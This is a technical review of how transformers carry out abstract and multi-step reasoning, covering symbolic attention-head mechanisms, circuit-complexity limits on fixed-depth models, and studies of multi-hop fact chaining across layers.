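A rule such as "repeat the first word" has to work for any word, so linking two particular items is not enough. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied two such rules, ABA and ABB, in Llama 3 70B. An ABA prompt might contain the examples "cup tree cup" and "lamp road lamp", followed by "fish door". The correct next word is "fish", whereas under ABB it would be "door". Yang and colleagues chose the words at random so that associations between them wouldn't help. With two complete examples, the model was right 95% of the time.

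They attribute this to three groups of attention heads at different depths. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads attend from the third word of each example to the earlier word that matches it, and collect mainly that word's position within the example. The third words "cup" and "lamp" therefore receive the same mark, which stands for the variable A. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads collect these marks at the end of the prompt and predict that the next item is an A. In late layers, retrieval heads find the word assigned to A in the unfinished example and copy it. Yang and colleagues compare retrieval to dereferencing, in which a program follows a variable to its value.

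To test this account, they built pairs of prompts in which the same word ends an example but stands for A in one prompt and B in the other, as in "cup tree cup" and "tree cup cup". Copying a head's output from one prompt into the other should push the model towards the other answer if the head carries the variable, and change nothing if it carries only the word. A few heads shifted the answer this way, at the positions and depths that the account predicts.

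Yang and colleagues then disabled heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones. For each of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they disabled low-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to get the same result. The copying tests used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so these tests can't show why it makes errors.

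Researchers already knew of ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Symbolic induction heads are mostly different heads, since the scores for the two functions have a correlation of only 0.13. Symbolic induction scores correlate much more strongly, at 0.82, with scores for producing function vectors, which encode the task that a set of examples demonstrates.

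The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why a model's reasoning can depend on the subject matter. The final version of the study adds analogies between letter strings and between words, and covers 13 models from four families. The evidence is strong in three families and ambiguous in the oldest, GPT-2.

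Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), traced the three stages in three model families while varying the number of examples in the prompt. The stages were already working when accuracy was still low. Transferring activations between runs with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% with one example in the prompt, and from 1% to 56% with none. A wrong answer on such a task can therefore come from a weak signal in a circuit that the model already has.

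### Where the variables come from

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. They averaged the activations at the third word over many ABA prompts, did the same for many ABB prompts, and used the difference between the two averages to turn one rule's signal into the other's. Their main measure, the flip rate, is how often the network then gives the answer the other rule requires. A high flip rate indicates that the network represents the rule separately from the words.

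Training on more varied data raised the flip rate. In 12-layer transformers, the rate was near 0% after training on 200 different prompts and 100% after training on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it was 5% when the training data contained two rules and 95% when the data contained ten. Li and Webb took these measurements when each network first reached 95% accuracy. Some of the networks with small vocabularies developed a high flip rate long after their accuracy had stopped improving.

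In another experiment, half of the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. Accuracy on prompts that kept these roles stayed near 100%, but the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but networks with a larger vocabulary passed. The 100-token networks had learned something close to the John-agent and Mary-patient units that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised.

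The architecture mattered much less. A plain network with four hidden layers and no attention had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, and a similar network with eight hidden layers did equally well on a task of linking names to attributes. Both received short, fixed-length inputs with every token in a known place, so attention may still be necessary for ordinary text. The transformers had the same layout as the smallest GPT-2 model and developed abstraction heads, so GPT-2's weak results in the study by Yang and colleagues are more likely due to its training than its architecture, at least for this first stage.

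### From storing a structure to operating on it

A vector can store a structure that the network can't use. Each operation needs a layer whose weights perform it, and that layer must come after the ones that compute its inputs. In Llama, the induction heads use marks from the abstraction heads to select A, and only then can the retrieval heads copy the right word. If training had put the retrieval heads below the induction heads, they would run too early to copy it.

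Li and Webb's small transformers had no symbolic induction or retrieval heads, but they too worked in stages. Heads in an early layer identified the rule. The middle layers then rotated the last token's vector according to that rule, which moved the right word into the part of the vector that determines the output. Li and Webb trained simple classifiers on these vectors, and the classifiers could identify which word was A and which was B in layers 0 to 4, and the correct answer in layers 7 to 11.

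Nesting alone doesn't require more layers. Successive extractions merge into one matrix multiplication as long as the path through the structure is known in advance, as with "the agent of the second clause". But sometimes the path depends on the data. If a text gives y the value 7 and then sets x equal to y, the network has to look up x to get y, and then look up y to get 7. The second lookup depends on the result of the first, so it must happen in a later layer.

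## What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

If each dependent lookup needs a later layer, any network with a fixed number of layers should fail on a long enough chain of lookups. This is hard to prove, because a network might compute the answer without following the chain. Most known results therefore compare transformers with logic circuits, whose limits complexity theorists have studied for decades.

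### Circuits of constant depth

A circuit passes bits through gates, each of which computes one bit from the bits it receives. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its input bit. The circuit has no loops. Its size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Because a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, theorists study families with one circuit for each input length n.

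AC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve if the depth is the same for every n, the size grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and AND and OR gates can read any number of bits. TC0 has the same limits but also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. AC0 circuits can add two n-bit numbers, but multiplying them requires TC0 circuits.

Majority gates let a circuit count, because adding constant 0s or 1s to a majority gate's inputs makes it test whether at least k of the n input bits are 1. A circuit can use these gates to compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s is even or odd. It uses one gate for every k from 1 to n. On the input 1011, the gates for 1, 2 and 3 output 1 and the gate for 4 outputs 0, so the input has exactly three 1s. The circuit then checks whether, for some odd k, the gate for k is on and the gate for k + 1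 is off. A longer input needs more gates but no more depth. Without majority gates this can't work, since theorists proved in the 1980s that AC0 contains neither parity nor majority.

### Turning a transformer into a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, show how to build a circuit that simulates a transformer. They assume that each token's vector fits into c·log₂ n bits, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. That is enough to record the positions of a few other tokens, but not enough to store the whole text.

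A vector of c·log n bits has only n^c possible values, so a circuit can compute any function of it with a lookup table. Each possible value has its own AND gate to detect it, and OR gates combine the results into the output bits. Including the NOT gates at the input, the circuit has depth 3 and size about n^c.

One transformer layer then takes five steps. A table computes the attention score for every pair of tokens, with all pairs side by side. The circuit adds up the n scores for each token, which requires majority gates and some depth d⊕ that doesn't depend on n. A second set of tables multiplies each vector by its share, another addition sums the n results, and a last table combines the heads and applies the per-token network. The three tables and two additions have a total depth of 9 + 2d⊕. Computing the initial vectors takes another 3, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit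 of depth

3 + (9 + 2d⊕)·L

For 96 layers, the circuit's depth is 867 + 192d⊕. A longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC0.

In an unrestricted family, the circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated, so together they could encode the answers to a problem that no program can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal rule this out by showing that a single program with very little memory can generate all the circuits. Strobl (2023), in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*, proved the same for a simplified kind of attention.

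The result depends on the kind of attention and on numerical precision, the number of bits per number. In unique hard attention, a token receives only the value of the one token with the highest score. In average hard attention, it receives the average over all tokens that tie for the highest score. Deployed models use softmax, but theorists often find the hard versions easier to analyse. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known results:

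| Attention | Precision | Class that contains every solvable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any | AC0 |
| Softmax or average hard | Constant | AC0 |
| Softmax or average hard | Proportional to log n | TC0 |

Precision matters because counting by attention means averaging over n tokens, which gives each token a share of 1/n. A number with ten binary digits after the point can't represent 1/4,000 and rounds it to zero. With log n digits, the format can still represent 1/n as the text grows. More precision than that doesn't help much, since Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC0*, showed that transformers stay within TC0 even at precisions far beyond practical ones.

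These results are upper limits, and a given transformer may fall well short of them. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) showed exactly what transformers can compute when the input is padded with filler symbols, which let the transformer do more work in parallel. With enough filler, transformers with constant precision compute exactly AC0, and those with growing precision compute exactly TC0. The results are the same for softmax and average hard attention, and making the vectors wider than needed to distinguish all n positions does not change them.

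### Parity is within reach

Parity is the best-known example of a task that transformers supposedly can't do. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves this for hard attention. For softmax attention, it proves only that changing one bit affects the output less and less as the input gets longer, so the model can't keep assigning high probability to the right answer. A transformer that always gave the right answer a probability of 50.01% would make no mistakes, but its training loss would be barely better than that of guessing.

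Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then built a two-layer softmax transformer that computes parity exactly. In the first layer, attention averages the bits, which gives k/n if k of the n bits are 1. The layer then compares this average with each token's position and marks only the token at position k. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones. The first head's output minus the second's is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even. On 1011, the average is 3/4, so the third token is marked and the answer is odd. For inputs of even length, the size of this difference is less than 2/n². With 1,000 bits, it is less than two millionths, an example of the fading signal that Hahn described.

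Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that one softmax layer cannot compute parity. They count how many bits of an input would change the answer if flipped, and average this over all inputs. For parity on an input of n bits, the average is n, because every flip changes the answer. For any function that a single layer can compute, the average grows no faster than √n times a power of log n. They also built a four-layer transformer that computes parity with ordinary softmax attention and without the unrealistic features of earlier constructions, such as position signals that depend on the length of the whole text. Their construction also works in models where positions cannot attend to later ones.

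Parity is in TC0, so theory excludes it only for transformers with unique hard attention or constant precision. Some recent work still overstates this limit. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) lists parity among the fundamental barriers for attention-based models and cites Hahn as having proved, under certain continuity assumptions, that self-attention can't compute it. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) describes Hahn's result in similar terms but adds that the limits seem to apply only to unrealistically long inputs.

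Training is a separate obstacle. Suitable weights for computing parity exist, but training a transformer to compute it accurately seems extremely difficult, according to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025). This fits Shoshani and Shamir's result that gradient descent barely makes progress on parity in ordinary networks.

### Rearranging five objects

Counting solves parity because the order of the bits doesn't matter. Suppose instead that a text lists n rearrangements of five cups in a row, such as "swap the first and third cups", and the task is to give the final order. Counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough, because swapping the first two cups and then the second and third gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order.

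Any two consecutive rearrangements can be replaced by a single one. A circuit can therefore reduce eight rearrangements to four, then two, then one, in three rounds, and n rearrangements to one in about log n rounds. This puts the task in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve in depth proportional to log n with at most two inputs per gate. TC0 lies inside NC1, but nobody knows whether the two classes are different.

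In 1989 David Barrington proved that the five-cup task is as hard as any problem in NC1, because a list of rearrangements of five objects can encode any NC1 computation. If the constant-depth circuits of TC0 could solve this task, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. Most theorists expect the classes to differ, in which case no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve the task for lists of every length. This argument requires at least five objects. With four, the rearrangements break down into stages that counting can handle, so the task is in TC0.

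*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves more under a slightly stronger assumption. It considers only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, and shows that on long random lists of these, a constant-depth circuit does essentially no better than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60. The proof disguises a difficult list as a random one by inserting random rearrangements and their reverses between neighbouring items. Anyone who knows what was inserted can convert the answer for the disguised list into the answer for the original. A circuit with even a small advantage on random lists could therefore solve every list by processing many disguised copies and comparing the results.

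He and colleagues also trained small transformers on this task, using the correct running result at every position as a training signal. In a single forward pass, models with 2, 4 and 8 layers tracked roughly the first 8, 30 and 110 rearrangements, respectively. These limits hardly changed for longer lists.

The experiment fits the theory, but the theory doesn't predict those numbers. If each of eight layers combined results in pairs, a token could cover 2^8 = 256 rearrangements, more than twice as many as the 8-layer model handled. Training may therefore account for part of the limit. Another of their tests supports this. They trained models on a different set of 60 operations, for which a constant-depth solution exists. On lists of 128, the models got only a quarter of the answers right, because they had learned the part of the solution that relies on counting but not the rest.

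### Following eight pointers

A chain of lookups allows a similar shortcut. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) studies pointer chasing, a task in which every cell of a list contains the number of another cell. The solver starts at cell 1 and jumps a given number of times. In the example below, the row for one step is the list itself. Eight jumps from cell 1 lead to cells 4, 9, 2, 7, 5, 10, 3 and 6.

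```
cell        1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8    9   10
1 step      4    7    6    9   10    8    5    1    2    3
2 steps     9    5    8    2    3    1   10    4    7    6
4 steps     7    3    4    5    8    9    6    2   10    1
8 steps     6    4    5    8    2   10    9    3    1    7
```

The obvious method makes one jump per layer. A token at the end of the text looks up cell 1 and gets 4. In the next layer, it looks up cell 4 and gets 9. It reaches 6 after eight layers.

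Pointer doubling takes three rounds, one for each of the lower rows. In the first round, every cell looks up the cell it points to and copies the pointer it finds there. Cell 1 points to cell 4, which contains 9, so cell 1's two-step result is 9. In the second round, cell 1 looks up cell 9, whose two-step result is 7, so four steps from cell 1 lead to 7. In the third round, it looks up cell 7, whose four-step result is 6, so eight steps lead to 6. Ten rounds would cover 1,024 steps. Doubling uses 30 lookups here instead of eight, but attention processes all tokens in parallel. The transformers that Wang and colleagues analysed join short chains into longer ones in the same way.

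Doubling only works if each cell can attend to the cell it points to. Every cell can do this in an encoder, a transformer in which all tokens can attend to one another. Language models that generate text are decoders, in which causal masking stops a token from attending to anything later in the text. If the cells appear in numerical order, cell 1 can't attend to cell 4. The last token can attend to the whole list, so it can still follow the chain one jump per layer.

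Masking alone doesn't rule out every shortcut. Cell 9 points back to cell 2, so it can fetch cell 2's pointer even in a decoder. If all pointers point forwards and no two point to the same cell, each cell can attend to the earlier cell that points to it and use doubling in the reverse direction. To prove that a decoder needs one layer per step, theorists had to design a task that blocks all such shortcuts.

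### How much one layer can pass on

Peng and colleagues first considered a single layer that has to chain two lookups. The text lists everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and ends with the question "What is the profession of John's mother?" Each list has n entries.

The proof uses a scenario with three people. Grace knows all the mothers, Faye knows all the professions, and Xavier has to answer the question. Both women can send messages to Xavier, but they can't talk to each other. Even if Grace tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen, Faye doesn't know that Xavier needs Helen's profession. With n possible professions there are n^n possible lists, so Faye has to send n·log n bits to be sure that Xavier can look up any entry.

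In an attention layer, the tokens in Faye's part of the text affect the answer only through sums. In each of the H heads, they contribute one vector of d numbers to the weighted sum of values and one number to the total by which softmax divides. With p bits per number, that is H(d + 1)p bits in total. If this is R bits less than n·log n, the layer must get some questions wrong, and the probability of an error on a random question is at least R/(3n·log n).

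For a layer with 96 heads of 128 entries each, as in GPT-3, and 16-bit numbers, the limit is 198,144 bits. That is enough for lists of about 14,000 people. With 20,000 people, the layer would get at least 10% of questions wrong. A second layer removes the problem, because the first layer can find Helen and the second can find her profession. Peng and colleagues suspected that models with many layers share the weakness, but their proof for function composition covers only a single layer.

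### One layer too few

Chen and colleagues proved the first such result for decoders with more than one layer without relying on an unproved assumption. In their task, the text contains L tables z_L, …, z_1, followed by a starting value z_0 and a query made up of the numbers w_1, …, w_(L−1). The solver has to compute

i_1 = z_1(z_0), i_2 = z_2(w_1, i_1), …, i_L = z_L(w_(L−1), i_(L−1))

The tables appear in reverse order, so a token in z_1 can attend to z_2. But finding the right entry there requires w_1, which comes at the end of the text, where masking hides it from the token. There are too many possible values of w_1 to compute a result for each in advance. Each table is also much larger than the one used just before it in the calculation, so one table's tokens can't hold a copy of the next table used.

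The proof replaces the transformer with a row of players, each holding one piece of the text. Each layer corresponds to one round of messages, and information passes only from earlier pieces to later ones. A player can receive at most 2Hdp bits from each earlier player for every token it holds. The earlier player may look at what the later one knows when writing its message but must then forget it, just as an earlier token's vector doesn't store a later token's query. The players have unlimited computing power, so a transformer can't solve any problem that they can't.

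The proof then keeps track of a large set of possible tables that have led to identical messages so far. Even after L rounds, this set contains two versions of z_L that differ in the very entry the query asks for. The last player has received the same messages in both cases, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them. It follows that an L-layer decoder fails whenever

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

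One extra layer is enough to solve the task. With L + 1 layers, the last token reads the starting value in the first layer and one table entry in each later layer. This requires one head per layer and vectors whose size grows only with a power of log n. An encoder needs at most 2·log L + 1 layers, because its first layer can pass the query to every token and the others can use doubling. For L = 64, a small decoder needs 65 layers, while an encoder needs at most 13.

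A similar lower bound for encoders is probably far off. Chen and colleagues show that encoders can simulate circuits in which each gate's output depends only on how many of its inputs are 1. Proving that 18-layer encoders must grow with some fixed power of n would therefore give new limits on such circuits of depth only three, and that would be a breakthrough in circuit theory. For decoders, *Indexing* (2026) notes that nobody has yet proved a lower bound for several layers with unlimited precision.

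### The bounds at realistic sizes

The condition in the theorem by Chen and colleagues almost never holds in practice. For L = 2 the exponent is 2^(−8), or 1/256, so for a text of 1,000,000 tokens the threshold is

1,000,000^(1/256) ≈ 1.06

In GPT-3, with 16-bit numbers, Hdp is 196,608. The theorem would apply to a two-layer model of that width only if the text had about 10^1355 tokens, and models with more layers would require an even longer text. The theorem shows that the last layer can make a difference, but it does not rule out any model that anyone could use.

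Stronger bounds exist for architectures that rely less on attention. State-space models carry a fixed-size summary forward through the text instead of looking back at individual tokens. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) considers K functions on N values and L layers, with K at least L + 3 and K − L odd. The model must then pass on at least on the order of N/((L + 1)K²) bits. For five functions on a million values and two layers, this is about 13,000 bits, times an unspecified constant.

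Many current models, including Kimi K3 and Gemma 3, use blocks that combine one full attention layer with several layers that need less computation. Eitan, Yehudai and Maron (2026), in *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval*, prove that the capacity of a single block must grow at least in proportion to √n to compose two functions on n values. A block of width 4,096 with 16-bit numbers has a capacity of at least 65,536, so, ignoring constant factors, the bound only matters above about four billion values. In their experiments, however, existing hybrid designs struggled to compose two functions on much smaller problems. A real model also stacks many blocks, so the bound for one block doesn't apply to the whole model.

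The TC0 result has a similar gap between theory and practice. GPT-3 reads up to 2,048 tokens, and each of its vectors contains 196,608 bits at 16-bit precision. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation uses lookup tables, and a table for a single vector of this size would need 2^196,608 gates. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are only about 2^32,000 possible texts of 2,048 tokens, so a circuit that large could store the right answer to each of them. Smaller circuits can do the same arithmetic, but membership in TC0 depends only on how size and depth grow with the input length n, so it doesn't rule out any function at a single fixed length.

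The conjectured limit for the five-cup task would also still allow very long sequences of rearrangements. Combining a million rearrangements in pairs takes 20 rounds, and GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it would have more than enough layers if training could find weights that do this. Fixed depth is more likely to matter for problems with no known method that takes so few rounds. One of Merrill and Sabharwal's examples is deciding whether a set of simple if-then rules is free of contradictions. If TC0 doesn't contain every problem that programs can solve in polynomial time, which is also unproved, no fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can do this for rule sets of every size.

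Under the relevant assumptions, these results show that better training can't make a model of fixed depth and logarithmic precision solve such tasks exactly at every input length. The results apply to a constant number of forward passes, so a model can avoid this limit by writing out enough intermediate steps or by repeating its layers more often for longer inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture that processes text as much in parallel as the transformer has similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff, because parallelism also makes it practical to train transformers on huge amounts of text.

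When a deployed model fails on a short problem, its fixed number of layers is usually not the cause. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the starting orientation of an object, a list of 4 to 16 rotations and a table with the result of every rotation. Without writing out steps, no model named the correct final orientation more than 3% of the time, compared with 1.7% for guessing. The models did just as badly on a version in which the order of the operations doesn't matter. They failed even on lists of four operations, which need only four lookups, although these models have dozens of layers.

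## Chaining facts stored in different layers

A chain of two lookups needs only two layers in the right order, and even small language models have a dozen. Any layer can read facts supplied in the text. But a language model recalls most facts from its weights, and each layer has its own weights. Because the layers run in a fixed order, a forward pass can no longer look up a fact stored only in a layer it has already passed.

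Completing the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" takes two facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call each lookup a hop and the unstated intermediate result, here Lennon, the bridge entity.

Suppose that in a 32-layer model, layer 8 stores the fact that "Imagine" is by John Lennon, and layer 20 stores the fact that Lennon married Yoko Ono. At layer 8, the vector at "Imagine" comes to represent Lennon. Attention in the middle layers copies this to the last token, "is", and layer 20 adds Ono. If the two facts were swapped, the vector would not represent Lennon until layer 20, and layer 8, which could have turned Lennon into Ono, would already have run.

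The second model would still answer correctly when tested on either fact alone. Completing "The performer of Imagine is" needs only the fact in layer 20. Layer 8 can complete "The spouse of John Lennon is" because the prompt already contains Lennon's name. The model fails only when it has to work out the name first.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses this idea to predict how often a model can chain facts. Earlier research suggests that each fact is stored mostly in a few neighbouring layers. If facts were stored in random layers, two of them would be in the right order half of the time, so a model with no other difficulty should answer about 50% of two-hop questions, or more if it stores some facts in several places. By the same reasoning, it would answer one in six three-hop questions, since only one of the six possible orders is right,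 and one in 24 four-hop questions.

### Where the two lookups happen

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this order in six LLaMA and Pythia models with 32 to 80 layers. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and for each model removed those it could answer from half the information. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" for any model that produced "Yoko Ono" for "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

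To find out what a vector represents, the researchers inserted it into a second prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder. The inserted vector replaces the placeholder's own. If the model then describes John Lennon, the vector contained enough information to identify him. On questions that the 32-layer LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average, at the token that ends the first hop ("Imagine" in the example). The answer first became readable at layer 13.5 on average, at the last token. In the 80-layer LLaMA 3 70B, the averages were 27.1 for the bridge entity and 30.7 for the answer.

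Biran and colleagues also collected questions that a model got wrong although it completed both single facts correctly. The bridge entity was readable in 41% to 78% of these failures, depending on the model, so the first hop had often worked. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9, three layers later than in successes, which fits the idea that the first hop came too late for the second. The results for the other models are less clear, since the bridge entity came later in failures in four of the six and slightly earlier in the other two.

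The researchers then tested whether the late result could be used if it passed through earlier layers again. They ran a question once, saved one token's vector at a later layer, and ran the question again with that vector inserted at the same token in an earlier layer, so the layers in between processed it twice. This procedure, called back-patching, corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. Because it changed no weights, the model must already have contained the information needed to answer correctly in these cases.

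These percentages make back-patching look better than it is, because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has about 500 such pairs and an 80-layer model more than 3,000. They say that back-patching is not practical unless someone finds a way to choose the layers in advance.

Back-patching also doesn't show whether the second fact is stored in too low a layer or the first hop needs more processing. In LLaMA 2 13B, both may happen. At the token that ends the first hop, the most useful vectors came from low layers, where the first hop is still under way, but at the last token they came from high layers.

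### Facts that only the lower layers contain

It is hard to know which layers of a pretrained model contain a fact or how often the training data combined that fact with others. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided this uncertainty by training an 8-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. Their main example has 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts. Every fact appeared in training on its own. The training data also included many two-hop combinations of 95% of the facts, but none that used the other 5%.

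After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered over 99% of its training examples correctly, but never more than 9.2% of new combinations of facts from the 95%. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered almost all of these new combinations correctly. Researchers call such a late change from memorising to generalising "grokking". The network still answered no combinations of facts from the other 5% correctly, even after 2 million steps.

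Wang and colleagues swapped vectors between runs and found that the trained network looks up the first fact in the layers up to layer 5 and the second fact in later layers. Many facts must therefore be stored in both sets of layers. Two full copies of the facts come to 80,000 items, whereas memorising every combination would mean storing more than 300,000, since there are 7.2 two-hop examples for each fact in the 95%. Weight decay, a common training rule that keeps weights small, pushes training towards the more compact solution.

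Training pushes the upper layers to store a fact only if some training example uses it as the second hop, and the 5% are never used that way. When Wang and colleagues tested combinations of these facts, the network had the correct bridge entity at layer 5, as usual, but the upper layers didn't contain the fact needed for the second hop.

A further experiment confirms this. The last four layers used the same weights as the first four, so anything the lower half learned was also available in the upper half. The network still had eight layers, but it now learned to combine facts it had seen only individually, though much more slowly than it learned the rest. Running each layer's weights at only one step is therefore the restriction in the fixed order that does the harm here.

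In another experiment, the network had to compare two entities, for example by age. This also takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can do both at once, at different tokens. An ordinary 8-layer transformer learned this task even for facts it had seen only on their own.

### What each extra hop costs

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, studied questions with up to four hops. They trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture, which has 12 layers, from scratch on questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" The larger of their two data sets has 500 people and 20 relations. They trained the network on every individual fact and a sample of the multi-hop questions, then tested it on the remaining questions. The table gives the smallest number of training questions they tried that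 led to more than 80% accuracy.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Three hops took 10 times as much data as two, and four hops took 100 times as much. On the smaller set, with 250 people and 10 relations, the factors were 5 and 20. The network's score jumped from 6.3% with a million four-hop questions to 100% with two million. Its training included only one in eight of the possible four-hop questions, so it wasn't just memorising.

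Longer chains need more training data mainly because they allow more combinations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the network learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples, so the extra length itself required hardly any more data.

The order of training also made a large difference. A network that started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, needed 100,000 four-hop questions and 132,000 shorter ones, instead of 2 million four-hop questions. Mixing all lengths from the start helped only modestly. This is a little surprising, since Wang, Nichani and colleagues proved that gradient descent can also learn a related task from mixed lengths.

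The trained network works through the hops layer by layer at the last token. Yao and colleagues showed this by taking pairs of questions that differed in the entity at one hop and copying the last token's vector from one run into the other. Changing the first bridge entity affected the answer most at layer 1 and very little at higher layers. The second mattered mainly at layers 2 and 3, and later ones at still higher layers.

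They also trained shallower networks on the smaller data set, with enough data for the 12-layer network to succeed:

| Layers | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

To get above 90%, the network needed one more layer for each extra hop. Yao and colleagues back this up with a theorem. For k hops, a transformer with H heads, vectors of d numbers and p bits per number needs at least

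L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers for some sets of relations. The proof uses the fact that the question names all the relations before the person. Masking stops the relation tokens from attending to the person, so they can only pass on information about what the chain of relations does to anyone. The four tokens from the name onwards can collect at most 4LpdH bits of this information. But two simple relations are enough to build exponentially many different chains of length k, and telling these apart takes more than k/2 bits. The bound follows from comparing the two numbers.

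The theorem assumes that the attention shares don't depend on the person in the question. Otherwise, the last tokens could collect different information for different people, and the limit of 4LpdH bits would no longer hold. Yao and colleagues see no obvious way this would make the task easier, but they leave open whether the theorem is true without the assumption.

The bound is also very weak at realistic sizes. For their network with 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the theorem requires a second layer only for chains of more than 1.2 million hops. It can't explain why two layers were too few for four hops. A four-hop chain in the larger data set starts from one of 100 people and ends at one of 100 others, so listing the end point for every starting person takes about 660 bits, and a single vector in this network has over 12,000. In principle, the network could combine the relations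 before it reads the name, much as pointer doubling combines short jumps into long ones. The trained network used one layer per hop, but nobody has proved that a network of this size has to.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Real language models may be less orderly than networks trained only on such questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Biran and colleagues' decoding method to questions with up to four hops that GPT-J, an older open model, or Llama 3 8B answered correctly. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the first bridge entity became readable at the end of the starting entity's name at layer 5.6 on average. The final answer became readable at the last token earlier, at layer 4.2.

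At the last token, the order was completely reversed. The first bridge entity appeared at layer 19.4, the second at 13.2, the third at 6.1 and the answer at 4.2. With three hops, the answer appeared at layer 4.6, slightly after the first bridge entity but well before the second.

Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They also examined individual questions for which both the answer and the first bridge entity were readable in Llama 3. The answer became readable first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. They propose that early layers recall many associated entities at once, sometimes including the answer, and that attention in later layers extracts the relevant ones. They think back-patching helps by strengthening this early recall, whereas Biran and colleagues thought it helped by giving the second hop more layers.

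A network can't compute an answer that depends on a bridge entity until it has the bridge entity. If the answer appears first, either the network reached it without using the bridge entity or the decoding method detected it too early. The inversion is therefore evidence against the claim that pretrained models always work hop by hop, but not against the limit set by the order of the layers.

The decoding method may produce an answer that the original vector doesn't represent, because the second prompt also runs through the model's layers, which can do lookups of their own. A vector that represents only "spouse" and "Lennon" might be decoded as "Yoko Ono". Vectors from early layers also tend to produce common names, such as those of countries and cities, which can match the answer by chance. When Liu and colleagues applied two strict filters to exclude such errors, the answer's lead over the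 first bridge entity on four-hop questions in Llama 3 shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 with one filter and 0.8 with the other. In GPT-J, without filters, the answer appeared about four layers after the first bridge entity.

The method also misses information. In the study by Biran and colleagues, the method found the answer at the last token in only 71% to 86% of the questions that the models had answered correctly. A model may therefore have used the bridge entity even when the method detects it late or not at all.

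Still, some early answers probably come from shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen her name near "United States" can get this right without knowing the year. Their test set excludes questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. Liu and colleagues checked that the model could answer each hop separately, but that doesn't rule out a direct link between the first entity and the answer.

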